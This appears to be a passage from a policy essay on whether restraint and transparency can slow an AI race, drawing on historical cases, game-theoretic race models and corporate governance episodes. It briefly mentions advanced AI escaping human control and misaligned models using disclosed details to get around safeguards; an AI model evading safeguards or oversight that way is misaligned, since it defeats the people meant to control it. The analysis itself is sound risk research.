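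The Soviet Tu-144 did worse, carrying passengers on only 55 flights, many of them half-empty, before Aeroflot withdrew it from passenger service in 1978. It had first flown on the last day of 1968, just in time for a deadline the government had set five years earlier. An expert quoted by CNN blamed the rush on political pressure to beat the West.

The United States therefore gave up very little and did not need its rivals to follow. But its restraint did affect Concorde indirectly. In 1973 the FAA responded to public opposition by banning civil supersonic flights over land, as DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026) explains. The ban also covered foreign aircraft, and Concorde was worth less to airlines because it could not cross America at full speed. More expensive fuel and the arrival of wide-bodied jets also contributed to its failure.

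That ban may now be ending. Beveridge & Diamond's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the FAA called it outdated because pilots can now fly in ways that keep the sonic boom from reaching the ground. The agency was acting on President Trump's order "Leading the World in Supersonic Flight".

### Biological weapons

By the late 1960s the US Army was making germ weapons at a factory in Arkansas. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) lists seven living agents in the arsenal, including the bacteria that cause anthrax. Few members of Congress knew much about the country's chemical and biological programmes until NBC broadcast an item on chemical weapons in February 1969, according to Representative Richard McCarthy, whose account appears in the chronology CBW Events.

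Public criticism grew that year, partly because American forces were using tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. The administration began a review in May, and in November Nixon renounced biological weapons unconditionally and ordered the stockpile destroyed. The controversy helped put the subject on his agenda, but officials made the decision for their own reasons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests that they feared poorer countries would acquire germ weapons as a cheap counter to America's nuclear arsenal, and hoped to persuade them that the weapons were not worth having.

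The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons but kept making them. The convention did not provide for inspections. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* describes a Soviet programme called Ferment that was using genetic engineering to develop weapons before February 1975. According to *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases*, President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the offensive programme had continued since the convention began. *Nuclear blindness* reports that the United States and Britain were still challenging Russia about the programme in 1993.

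Soviet officials apparently did not believe that the Americans had stopped developing biological weapons. Ken Alibek, who helped to run the Soviet programme before he left for the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had thought Nixon's announcement was a trick. American intelligence had encouraged this belief. According to the historian Raymond Garthoff, double agents fed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. The Soviet leadership stepped up its own work at about the same time, though the reports may not have been the cause, since ambitious Soviet scientists were also asking for money. Even so, telling a rival that one's restraint is fake gives it a strong reason not to show restraint itself.

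Even so, the United States seems to have lost little. It could threaten nuclear retaliation against a biological attack, so *L* in the earlier calculation was small, although *p* turned out to be close to zero. American officials were also lucky, because they gave up their biological weapons without knowing how large the Soviet programme would become.

### The landmine ban

Civil society played a much larger part in the ban on anti-personnel landmines. Charities and other campaigners formed the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. They worked with Canada and several smaller powers on a treaty outside the usual disarmament talks, where a single government could block agreement. In December 1997, 122 governments signed it in Ottawa, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

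The campaign still influenced some governments that did not join the mine ban treaty. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992 and hardly used them for the next three decades, though it kept a stockpile. Russia kept using them, and laid them on a huge scale after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving the treaty. They argued that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed more freedom to choose their weapons. Finland's government soon reached the same conclusion. The parliaments of all five countries approved withdrawal within about ten weeks.

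| Parliament | Vote in 2025 | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Latvia** | 16 April | 66 | 14 |
| **Lithuania** | 8 May | 107 | 0 |
| **Estonia** | 4 June | 81 | 1 |
| **Finland** | 19 June | 157 | 18 |
| **Poland** | 25 June | 413 | 15 |

Elected politicians cast these votes in public, and hardly any of them objected. A minefield mostly slows an invader, so they were not seeking dominance. But the votes suggest that people may stop accepting a limit once they fear a neighbour that ignores it. Finland and Poland had both joined the treaty in 2012, when Russia seemed less dangerous. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in, so leaving was not inevitable.

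### Genetically modified crops

European consumers turned against genetically modified (GM) crops in the late 1990s, just as farmers in North and South America were starting to plant them widely. The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. Its farmers still grow only one, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

This cost American exporters about $300 million a year in maize sales, by US officials' estimate. The United States, Canada and Argentina took the dispute to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that Europe had unduly delayed approvals. But European livestock farmers kept importing tens of millions of tonnes of soya a year, most of it GM. European voters had kept GM crops out of their own fields, but farmers in Brazil and Argentina had little reason to stop growing them while Europe still bought them for feed.

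Wheat was different, because people eat it directly and North American growers sell much of their harvest abroad. Monsanto, the American company that led the GM seed business, developed wheat that could survive the company's weedkiller. Many farmers in Canada and the United States opposed it because they feared that buyers in Europe and Japan would refuse their whole crop. Monsanto shelved the wheat in 2004. American farmers had to consider what European consumers would buy, even though those consumers had no say in American farm policy.

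Europe lost some research when the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina in 2012, citing a lack of acceptance of the technology in Europe. But European companies remained major seed sellers. In 2018 Bayer, another German company, bought Monsanto for about $63 billion, and BASF bought many of the seed businesses that regulators made Bayer sell. By 2020 these two, the American company Corteva, and the Chinese-owned Syngenta together sold about half of the world's commercial seed. Public resistance changed what Europeans grew but did not prevent a few companies from dominating the market. It may have helped the largest ones, since only they could easily afford years of regulatory tests.

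### What could stand in for participation in China

Consumers can influence a foreign company by refusing its products, but a foreign government that voters cannot remove is harder to influence. In an AI race, China's restraint therefore depends largely on whether anyone inside the country can press for it.

In *Shooting the Suns*, Bequelin (2026) sees little in Chinese society that could counterbalance the state. The authorities control the media, universities and online speech, and they do not tolerate independent organising. China therefore places its tightest restrictions on the form of participation that Hegre and colleagues linked most closely with peace. Bequelin adds that most Chinese people have seen technology bring better housing, transport and jobs. Their confidence in technology has causes other than censorship, and might survive if censorship ended.

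Public anger has still affected some rules. In 2020 a magazine reported that delivery riders were running red lights to meet an algorithm's deadlines, which caused an outcry. China's national rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, include protections for such workers. A Hangzhou academic sued a wildlife park in 2019 for requiring visitors to have their faces scanned, and in 2021 the Supreme People's Court issued guidance limiting facial recognition. Both complaints were about how companies treated people, and officials could address them without slowing AI development.

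Chinese companies and experts have more direct access. In April 2023, Chinese regulators published draft rules for generative AI and invited comments for a month. Critics called several of the demands unworkable, including one that developers guarantee the accuracy of their training data. The final version, published that July, asked developers only to take effective steps to improve it. The consultation therefore loosened the rules, as American companies hope consultations in their own country will.

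Some Chinese experts do want more caution. Andrew Yao, one of the country's most eminent computer scientists, has joined Western colleagues in warning that advanced AI could escape human control. Evangelista's work on Soviet arms control suggests that scientists can partly substitute for a free public, but only if leaders are willing to listen. Scientists may also argue against restraint, as the Soviet biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov did when he used his standing with the leadership to promote germ weapons based on genetic engineering.

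Most Chinese reactions to the slowdown calls of September 2026 were hostile to the terms, but less hostile to the idea that AI is dangerous. Two days after Amodei's essay, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) quoted Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, warned against using AI governance to lock in an existing technological lead. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, said the United States would not constrain China's progress.

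*AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026), a column in China Daily, accepted that fears of AI outrunning human control were "not entirely unfounded" but argued that the real question was how to develop and govern AI effectively. Neither article includes an offer to slow down. State bodies control both newspapers, so the articles are better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese people or researchers think.

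Xin's complaint has some merit. Since Amodei would limit the slowdown to the size of America's lead, a Chinese government that accepted matching limits would be agreeing to stay second. Even French leaders, who were America's allies, refused to give up Concorde, partly because they did not want to yield to the Americans.

### Why some restraint travelled

Restraint carried over best when the rival needed something from the country that held back. Concorde needed American airspace and North American wheat farmers needed European customers, so domestic decisions in the United States and Europe changed what was profitable abroad. This did not require either side to trust the other. The Soviet biological weapons programme needed no foreign customers or permission, and its managers could hide it from foreigners and from most Soviet citizens.

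Doubts within the rival country also helped restraint spread, but only if someone could act on them. Before Congress cancelled the American plane, British ministers had already concluded that Concorde was a waste of money, but they carried on because of the treaty. If the treaty had contained an exit clause, the American vote might have given them a good excuse to use it.

Fear of attack worked against restraint. American voters could ignore the Tu-144 because a faster Soviet airliner did not threaten their lives. Russia's mines were harder for Finns and Poles to ignore after Russian troops laid them across Ukraine.

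A race to build AI has features of several of these cases. Chinese companies that sell models abroad would have to obey their customers' local safety rules, so a limit that American or European voters demanded could apply to those companies without Beijing's consent. However, an AI system for China's armed forces would need no foreign buyers, so foreign voters would have to hope that Chinese leaders also thought the race too dangerous, and would need a way to verify whether they had stopped.

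## Whether transparency calms races or speeds them up

An inspector who could assure Americans that China had stopped building military AI might also reveal that the two countries were nearly tied, and rivals who learn that may race harder. Economists and political scientists have modeled how races change with how much the players know about one another. Their results conflict, largely because they make different assumptions about what a player can do with the information.

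### Knowing who is ahead

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster for everyone.

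Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

The table applies their formulas to a race between two teams and gives the chance of disaster.

| Range of capability (*μ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every capability |
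|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **2** | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **1** | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is the safest state in every row, because a team that doesn't know its own capability can't tell whether it needs to cut corners on safety. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams cut corners, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When all teams know each other's capabilities, even a strong leader cuts corners if the second team is close behind. For example, with enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead sets its safety level at 0.3 and accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

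The last row is an exception to the rule that more knowledge brings more danger. When teams are less hostile, sharing all information with every team can be safer than leaving each team to guess about its rivals. Openness might therefore do more good after two countries have reduced their hostility than before.

Two of the model's assumptions make knowledge look especially dangerous. The team with the top score always wins, so even the smallest lead decides the race. Each team also chooses its safety level only once, so it cannot offer to slow down if its rival does the same. It can use information about a rival only to work out how much safety to give up.

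### When a small lead decides the race

Luck matters in research, and a team that is slightly behind sometimes makes the discovery first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are two states' capabilities minus their safety levels, state 1 wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)]

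The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 77 per cent when it is 6 and 98 per cent when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the top scorer always wins, as Armstrong and his colleagues assumed.

In this model, learning about each other's capabilities can make states either more or less careful. States that find they are close in capability cut corners on safety, while those that find they are far apart relax, because the leader can be careful without much risk of losing and the laggard has little hope of catching up. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above 6. Below that, cutting corners adds too little to a state's chance of winning to make public knowledge the more dangerous of the two.

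The race for the first atomic bomb shows why the gap matters. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to support uranium research, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. The race also shows how decisiveness can change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. Secrecy grew as a bomb became more feasible.

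Emery-Xu and colleagues offer four further cases. Americans learned from the launch of Sputnik in 1957 that they were slightly behind the Soviet Union, and they launched their own satellite four months later. Most countries without nuclear weapons know they are far behind and have accepted inspections in return for civilian nuclear technology. During the missile-gap scare, American planners could not see Soviet forces, thought they were losing and built rapidly. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons, and its rivals did not speed up in response.

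These cases illustrate the model but do not test it. South Africa is an awkward example of a close rival, since it was never near the superpowers in nuclear technology. The United States hurried after Sputnik, but its haste is only weak evidence that it took greater risks with safety.

A large gap between bitter enemies may not calm their race either. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that when the two sides are only moderately hostile, the laggard leaves a risky technology alone until it catches up. When hostility is high, a larger gap makes the race more dangerous, presumably because the laggard would rather gamble than lose.

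It is unclear how decisive a small lead in AI is. If AI systems speed up the development of their successors, a lead of a few weeks could grow until nobody could close it, and *m* would be high. If progress depends on unpredictable discoveries, *m* would be lower. Public rankings already show roughly how close the best American and Chinese chatbots are, so any harm from knowing that the race is close may already have happened, and secrecy about unreleased models would not undo it.

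### Seeing a rival stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said he thought so, and Dario Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published in July, starts from this exchange. In its model, two companies keep scaling up a technology until they choose to stop for good. The more advanced company's progress creates a risk of disaster, which would end both companies' profits.

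A company gains from continuing as long as its profits grow faster than the hazard, meaning the rate at which disasters arrive. Suppose scaling makes profits grow at a rate of 0.5 a year, while the hazard starts at 0.1 a year and itself grows at a rate of 0.4. The hazard reaches 0.5 after

ln(0.5 / 0.1) / 0.4 ≈ 4 years

If each company can see immediately when the other stops, the race goes no further than four years. A company that stops at that point knows that its rival will notice and, with nobody left to outrun, will also prefer to stop, so neither has to fear stopping alone. Armstrong's teams lacked this assurance because they had no chance to respond to one another.

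Slow detection can destroy this assurance. After a company stops, its rival keeps pulling ahead, and the risk of disaster continues, until the rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh consider companies that have already reached the point where both should stop. Racing until disaster then becomes a stable outcome if the average delay in detecting a stop is longer than

(*λ* − *α* + *β*) / (*rα*)

Here *λ* is the hazard, *α* is the growth in a company's profits from its own progress, *β* is the loss from its rival's progress and *r* is the rate at which it discounts the future. In their example *λ* is 1, *α* is 0.5, *β* is 0.25 and *r* is 0.1, so the longest safe delay is 0.75/0.05, or 15 years. The limit is this long because the assumed danger is extreme, with a 63 per cent chance of disaster in each year of racing. If *λ* were 0.6, the limit would fall to seven years.

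With a longer detection delay, the companies might both stop, but they might also race until disaster. With a shorter delay, they always stop eventually, although each would like the other to stop first. If detection is fast, they overshoot the ideal stopping point by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

So far, each company has been sure that its rival would stop if stopping were in the rival's interest. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that the rival may be a type that never stops, whatever its interest. The table uses their numbers for a case in which each company thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop.

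| Average delay in detecting a stop | What can happen |
|---|---|
| **2.5 years** | Willing companies may all stop at once, or they may race until disaster |
| **1 year** | They always race until disaster |
| **1 month** | One can afford to stop first, and the chance that two willing companies never stop is at most 38% |

More transparency at first makes companies less likely to stop, because it makes waiting for proof that a rival has stopped less risky. When news of the rival takes years to arrive, a company that waits runs a high risk of disaster in the meantime, so it may as well stop at the agreed moment. When news takes a year, waiting is more attractive, but if both companies wait, neither stops. When news takes only a month, a company can stop first and expect a willing rival to follow before much harm is done.

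Rivals who distrust each other this deeply may therefore be worse off with a slow inspection system than with hardly any. But if there were an even chance that the rival was willing to stop, and the other numbers stayed the same, either company could risk stopping first with any delay of up to four years. If Landemore and Tang's public commitments raised trust that far, faster inspection would no longer carry the danger of making rivals worse off.

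### Capabilities that outsiders cannot see

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published in September, presents a model closer to Amodei's proposal. Companies can speed up or slow down whenever they like, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the most advanced released AI model gets ahead of safety research. Companies "pace" by keeping their AI models level with safety research.

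Pacing can last because a company that sees its rival start racing can race too. But a company can hide a new model until release. If safety research advances at half the top speed, a company that secretly races for six months gains three months' progress on its rival before anyone can respond. Fudenberg and Koh show that the longest delay in detection that pacing can survive depends on how dangerous racing is.

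Suppose a company's own progress at top speed makes its profits grow at a rate of 0.5, its rival's makes them shrink at 0.45, and it discounts the future at 10 per cent a year. If racing ahead of safety research brings a constant hazard of 3 per cent a year, the paper's formula lets companies keep pace with that research as long as they notice a rival speeding up within about three and a half months. At 5 per cent the allowable delay is 16 months, and at 10 per cent it is nearly four years. Below 2.5 per cent, companies race even if they can see a rival's every move immediately, and at 25 per cent or more they can keep to the slower pace however long the delay. Transparency therefore matters most when the hazard is between these two levels.

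Outside evaluators working within the companies could shorten the delay, provided rivals learned what they found. The calculation may understate the danger of secrecy because it assumes a model causes no harm before its release, but a company could lose control of a model that nobody outside knew about.

This appears to contradict Armstrong's result, because knowing a rival's progress helps here. The results differ because these companies have a pace to keep to and can respond when one of them breaks it. News that a rival is close behind would alarm a company that was trying to win, but it reassures one that is supposed to stay level with its rival.

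### Warnings that tell rivals too much

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and began helping software makers fix the flaws. The announcement also revealed to competitors that Anthropic had a model capable of finding such flaws. OpenAI soon expanded its own programme of cybersecurity access, though outsiders cannot tell whether the warning caused this. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses the episode to introduce a model of warnings that also reveal a developer's progress.

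A laboratory finds proof of a hazard and chooses whether to publish it. Its rival then decides whether to speed up. The rival knows that advanced laboratories are more likely to find hazards, and it wants to catch up with an advanced laboratory but not with a mediocre one. The model uses these quantities:

- *q* is the chance that a laboratory which finds a hazard is advanced.
- *u* is how likely the rival must think this is before speeding up pays.
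- *K_H* and *K_L* are the losses that an advanced and a less advanced laboratory suffer if the rival speeds up.
- *b* is what a laboratory gains by issuing a warning.
- *C* is the highest possible cost of preparing one.

If *q* is greater than *u*, the rival speeds up after a share *b*/*b*† of warnings, or after all of them if *b* exceeds *b*†, where

*b*† = *K_H* + (1 − *q*) × *u* × (*K_H* − *K_L*) / (*q* − *u*)

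If *q* = 0.6, *u* = 0.4, *K_H* = 3, *K_L* = 1, *C* = 6 and *b* = 1, then *b*† is 3 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 2)/0.2, or 4.6, so about 22 per cent of warnings lead the rival to speed up. *C* affects how many laboratories issue warnings but not this percentage.

The rival doesn't speed up after every warning. If it did, advanced laboratories would keep quiet, most warnings would come from mediocre ones, and the rival would no longer benefit from speeding up. With these numbers, the laboratories may also all stay silent, because *b* is so low that each could expect a warning to do it more harm than good.

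Suppose a government rewards warnings and *b* doubles to 2. The rival then speeds up after about 43 per cent of warnings. Laboratories also issue twice as many warnings, so the rival speeds up four times as often overall. The published warnings would look no different, since the share from advanced laboratories stays at 40 per cent.

Requiring every laboratory to publish the hazards it finds would be worse in this respect, because 60 per cent of the warnings would come from advanced laboratories and the rival would speed up after each one.

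Ding shows that voluntary warnings still reduce the overall risk of an accident if a laboratory's only reward for giving them is a lower chance of that accident, because such a laboratory warns others only when the benefit to defenders outweighs the danger from a faster rival. The reduction is no longer guaranteed if warnings also bring subsidies or publicity, or if a faster rival endangers people whose losses the laboratory ignores. Sam Altman dismissed Anthropic's announcement as "fear-based marketing". If he was right, publicity was part of Anthropic's reward, and the guarantee may not hold.

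A confidential channel to defenders removes much of the danger. If a confidential report is worth 0.8 to a laboratory and a public warning is worth 1, the rival speeds up after only (1 − 0.8)/3 of public warnings, or about 7 per cent. In Ding's own example, adding such a channel cuts that share from 61 to 8 per cent and makes warnings more than six times as effective at reducing accidents.

Ding assumes that the rival still has a chance of catching up. If the lead were too large to close, news of it would discourage the rival instead, as a wide gap can in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

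### Velikhov opens the gates

Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist in the networks of scientists that Evangelista studied, advised Mikhail Gorbachev. Between 1986 and 1989 he helped foreigners visit some of the Soviet Union's most secret military sites, in something close to an experiment in openness.

The Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons in August 1985. The United States refused to join, partly because American officials doubted they could detect cheating. In July 1986 Velikhov let scientists working with an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The US government kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. But Soviet leaders had now accepted foreign monitors on their territory, which they had resisted for decades. In 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each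 other's test sites.

In September 1987, three members of Congress and their advisers inspected a half-built radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Reagan administration had argued that the radar broke the 1972 treaty on missile defence. The visitors doubted that it could direct a defence against missiles, but its location broke the treaty, as the Soviet foreign minister admitted two years later. The Soviet government agreed to take it down. In this case, openness exposed a breach and may have made it harder to defend.

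In July 1989, American scientists visited a laser site at Sary Shagan that the Pentagon had described as a possible threat to satellites. They found that its lasers were far too weak to threaten satellites. On the same trip, they measured radiation from a nuclear warhead on a Soviet cruiser to test whether inspectors could detect such weapons at sea.

The laser visit shows how openness can reveal a gap and weaken a reason to race. But it came late, when relations were already improving, so its effect on American spending is hard to identify. The other visits also followed a change of Soviet leadership that had made agreement more likely. Vaynman has since argued that the uncertainty such changes create can enable arms control, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

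Velikhov also opened only some sites to foreigners. Soviet scientists secretly developed biological weapons throughout these years, so a foreigner who judged Soviet intentions by the open sites would have been too trusting.

### Proof that exposes targets

Governments seldom open their weapons programmes as Velikhov did. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to the fact that inspections thorough enough to show that a state is keeping its promise can also help an enemy attack it. For example, a country that proves it has only 100 missiles by showing where they are also shows its enemy where to strike.

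Suppose a rival will sign an agreement only if its inspectors see at least 70 per cent of a country's military sites. The country thinks it could not survive a surprise attack if the rival knew the location of more than half of those sites. No inspection plan meets both conditions, so the two countries keep arming even though both would prefer an agreement.

Iraq in the 1990s is one of Coe and Vaynman's main cases. The United Nations sent inspectors to confirm that Saddam Hussein had given up his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. He obstructed the inspectors, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq. The following month American officials acknowledged that spies had worked under cover in the inspection teams. Iraq therefore had good reason to fear inspection, even though obstructing the inspectors made it look guilty.

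Saddam told his American interrogator in 2004 that he had also worried about Iran discovering how weak Iraq was. His worry complicates the idea that rivals relax when they find they are far apart in strength. Evidence of weakness may calm a rival that wants only security, but it can embolden one that wants to dominate.

The conflict is sharper for technologies that armies and businesses share. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that inspectors must look more closely when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Each inspection also reveals more when the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. AI has both problems. The same data centre might train a medical model one week and a cyberweapon the next, and an inspector who checked every job would learn a great deal about the companies using it.

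### What to show, and to whom

Much of the disagreement about transparency disappears when one asks what outsiders would see.

| What outsiders can see | Example | Likely effect on a race |
|---|---|---|
| **Limits** | Whether a developer is keeping to an agreed ceiling | Calms it, if news of a stop or a breach travels quickly |
| **Hazards** | A model's ability to break into power grids | Makes it safer, but may hint at progress |
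| **Progress** | How capable unreleased models are | Supports an agreed limit, but can speed up close rivals that have none |
| **Methods** | Training techniques, computer code and model weights | Helps laggards catch up, except where the methods only improve safety |

Transparency about limits helps most, and inspections can be designed to reveal little else. Under New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty of 2010, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* credits that treaty and several earlier ones with making the two sides more predictable to each other. But even well-designed inspections depend on both governments wanting them to continue, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's inspections and data exchanges in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine.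 Similar inspections for AI might confirm how much computing power a training run used without copying the model or its data.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that developers disclose less about their models' risks than about their capabilities, scoring only 32 per cent on risks. This is the wrong balance for restraining a race, because competitors can measure themselves against the disclosed capabilities while the public learns little about the dangers.

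However, disclosing more detail about hazards would not always be safer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that openness about how companies use their own models would improve outside oversight, but acknowledges that the details could reveal a company's working methods to competitors, or help attackers and even misaligned models get around safeguards. Companies could send such details to defenders and regulators first, then publish a summary once the flaws are fixed.

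Openness about technical methods is the hardest kind to defend. Days after bombing Hiroshima in August 1945, the US government published a long account by the physicist Henry Smyth of how it had made the bomb. Smyth wanted citizens to know enough to decide what to do about nuclear weapons. The Soviet government printed tens of thousands of copies in translation, and its engineers learned which approaches had worked. They had better information from spies, so the report probably saved them little time. But citizens could have debated international control without knowing how the Americans separated uranium. In Bohr's open world, with universal access to scientific information, governments would have given rivals this kind of help deliberately.

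Confidential reporting limits public participation, because voters cannot act on what only regulators know. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that companies could give the government sensitive commercial information at little risk if the government kept it secure. But the report argues that public disclosure makes accountability much more likely, because journalists, researchers and campaigners can use the information. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the limits, any breaches and the general nature of the hazards, and to show evidence about progress only to inspectors both sides trust.

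Such a division is easier to set up before a race intensifies. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to make developers more secretive, which would leave the public with less information just as the risks grew.

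## Whether participation restrains companies

Private companies make most of the important decisions in the AI race, including how much to spend, how fast to train new models and whether to work for the armed forces. Members of the public, employees and local governments have tried to influence these decisions. A company can hold a survey or praise an open letter without changing its plans, so the test of participation is whether the company decided anything differently afterwards.

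### Workers on German boards

The best causal evidence on giving people a voice inside companies comes from Germany and does not concern AI. German stock corporations have an executive board, which runs the company from day to day, and a supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the executives and often has to approve large investments. Until 1994 the law gave workers at least a third of the supervisory seats in almost every stock corporation, however small. Parliament then abolished this rule for small corporations founded on or after 10 August 1994, but a last-minute political compromise kept it for existing ones.

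In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) compared 229 stock corporations founded within two years of the cutoff. A small corporation founded in July 1994 must have worker directors, while one founded that September has none, and there is little reason to expect the two to differ otherwise. As a check, they also looked at more than 12,000 limited-liability companies, which the reform did not affect.

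Economists had warned since the 1970s that worker directors would push up wages, leading owners to invest less. Jäger and colleagues found neither effect. Companies with worker directors paid between 0.4 and 2.3 per cent more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. They also had between 56 and 80 per cent more fixed assets per worker, such as buildings, machines and patents, though this estimate is so imprecise that the true figure could be anything from almost no difference to more than double.

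Companies with worker directors seem to have built up more capital, whereas we would expect them to have expanded less if workers were a cautious influence. One explanation is that workers care more about the company's long-term survival than about the next dividend, so they favour investment. A worker director at Siemens described the aim as safeguarding the company in the long term through investment and innovation. Jäger and colleagues also mention a less flattering possibility, that worker directors help managers build empires with money that shareholders would rather have taken out. Under either explanation, worker directors strengthen the company's drive to expand.

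The same may be true of AI companies. Their employees gain from growth through their jobs and often through shares, while most of the people an accident would hurt work elsewhere. In Jackson and Morelli's terms, employees, like executives, can have a bias above 1.

The comparison has limits. Few of the German companies had as many as 500 employees, and buying more machines is very different from seeking a decisive lead. The worker directors were also in a minority. On a board of nine, three worker directors need the votes of two of the six shareholder directors to block anything. German supervisory boards usually decide unanimously, so a minority may have more influence than its votes alone would give it. Even so, the study cannot show what workers would do with a majority.

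### Panels on how chatbots should behave

AI companies began to consult the general public in 2023. That May, OpenAI offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in democratic ways of setting rules for AI systems. It suggested questions such as when a chatbot should criticise public figures, and said the answers would not bind the company, at least at first.

In the exercise that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran the same year, participants proposed statements and voted on one another's using a website called Polis. The researchers turned the results into a "constitution", a list of principles for the model to follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) defines success as the model behaving the way the public prefers.

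Both projects had some effect on products. In March 2024 Anthropic added a principle about respecting disability rights to the constitution of its commercial models, and credited the public exercise for it. OpenAI set up a team to continue the work, and in 2025 it revised parts of its rules for model behaviour after surveying about 1,000 people worldwide. The changes were small, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, concluded that efforts to democratise alignment "do not seem to have been meaningfully adopted".

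Neither project appears to have asked anyone how fast the company should go, how large its models should be or whether it should work for the armed forces. In January 2024, the same month it published the lessons of its grants, OpenAI removed a blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies without consulting any of the panels.

The companies chose questions on which they could follow the public's advice with little harm to their business. A company can retrain a chatbot to be more even-handed at little expense, and may end up with a better product. A year's delay could lose it customers and investors, but the companies didn't ask the panels about slowing down. The panels therefore don't show whether public advice could slow a company. They do show that ordinary people can write rules a developer is able to use.

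A panel on the pace of a race would also have to settle whose views count. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that Anthropic's method is a kind of majority rule, since the principles that most participants choose govern everyone. A minority outvoted on a chatbot's manners can use another product, but the people outvoted or never asked about the pace of a race would include everyone abroad who shared the danger.

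### What employees have won and lost

Google's staff won the best-known victory. In 2017 the company agreed to help with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. By April 2018 more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen people resigned. In June managers told staff that Google would not renew the contract, and a week later Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. That October Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would comply with the new principles.

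The protest changed what Google did, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. By 2025 the software company Palantir had a Maven contract with a ceiling of almost $1.3 billion. Google also gave up very little at first, because its initial contract was worth about $9 million, less than 0.01 per cent of its parent company's annual revenue.

In February 2025 Google deleted its promise not to build weapons, which it had made less than seven years earlier. Demis Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, explained the new principles by pointing to "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", which they thought democracies should win. Employees had pressured Google into making the promise, but they had no formal power to keep it in place. Protest had also become riskier by then. In April 2024 Google had dismissed about 50 workers, by the protesters' count, after sit-ins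 against a contract with the Israeli government.

Employees at OpenAI staged a much larger protest in November 2023, in defence of their chief executive, Sam Altman. The board of OpenAI's parent charity, whose duty was to its mission rather than to investors, had dismissed him for not being "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Many employees were waiting to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, though loyalty and anger at the board's handling of the matter also played a part. By overruling the board that formally controlled the company, the staff weakened one of the few bodies with the power to restrain it.

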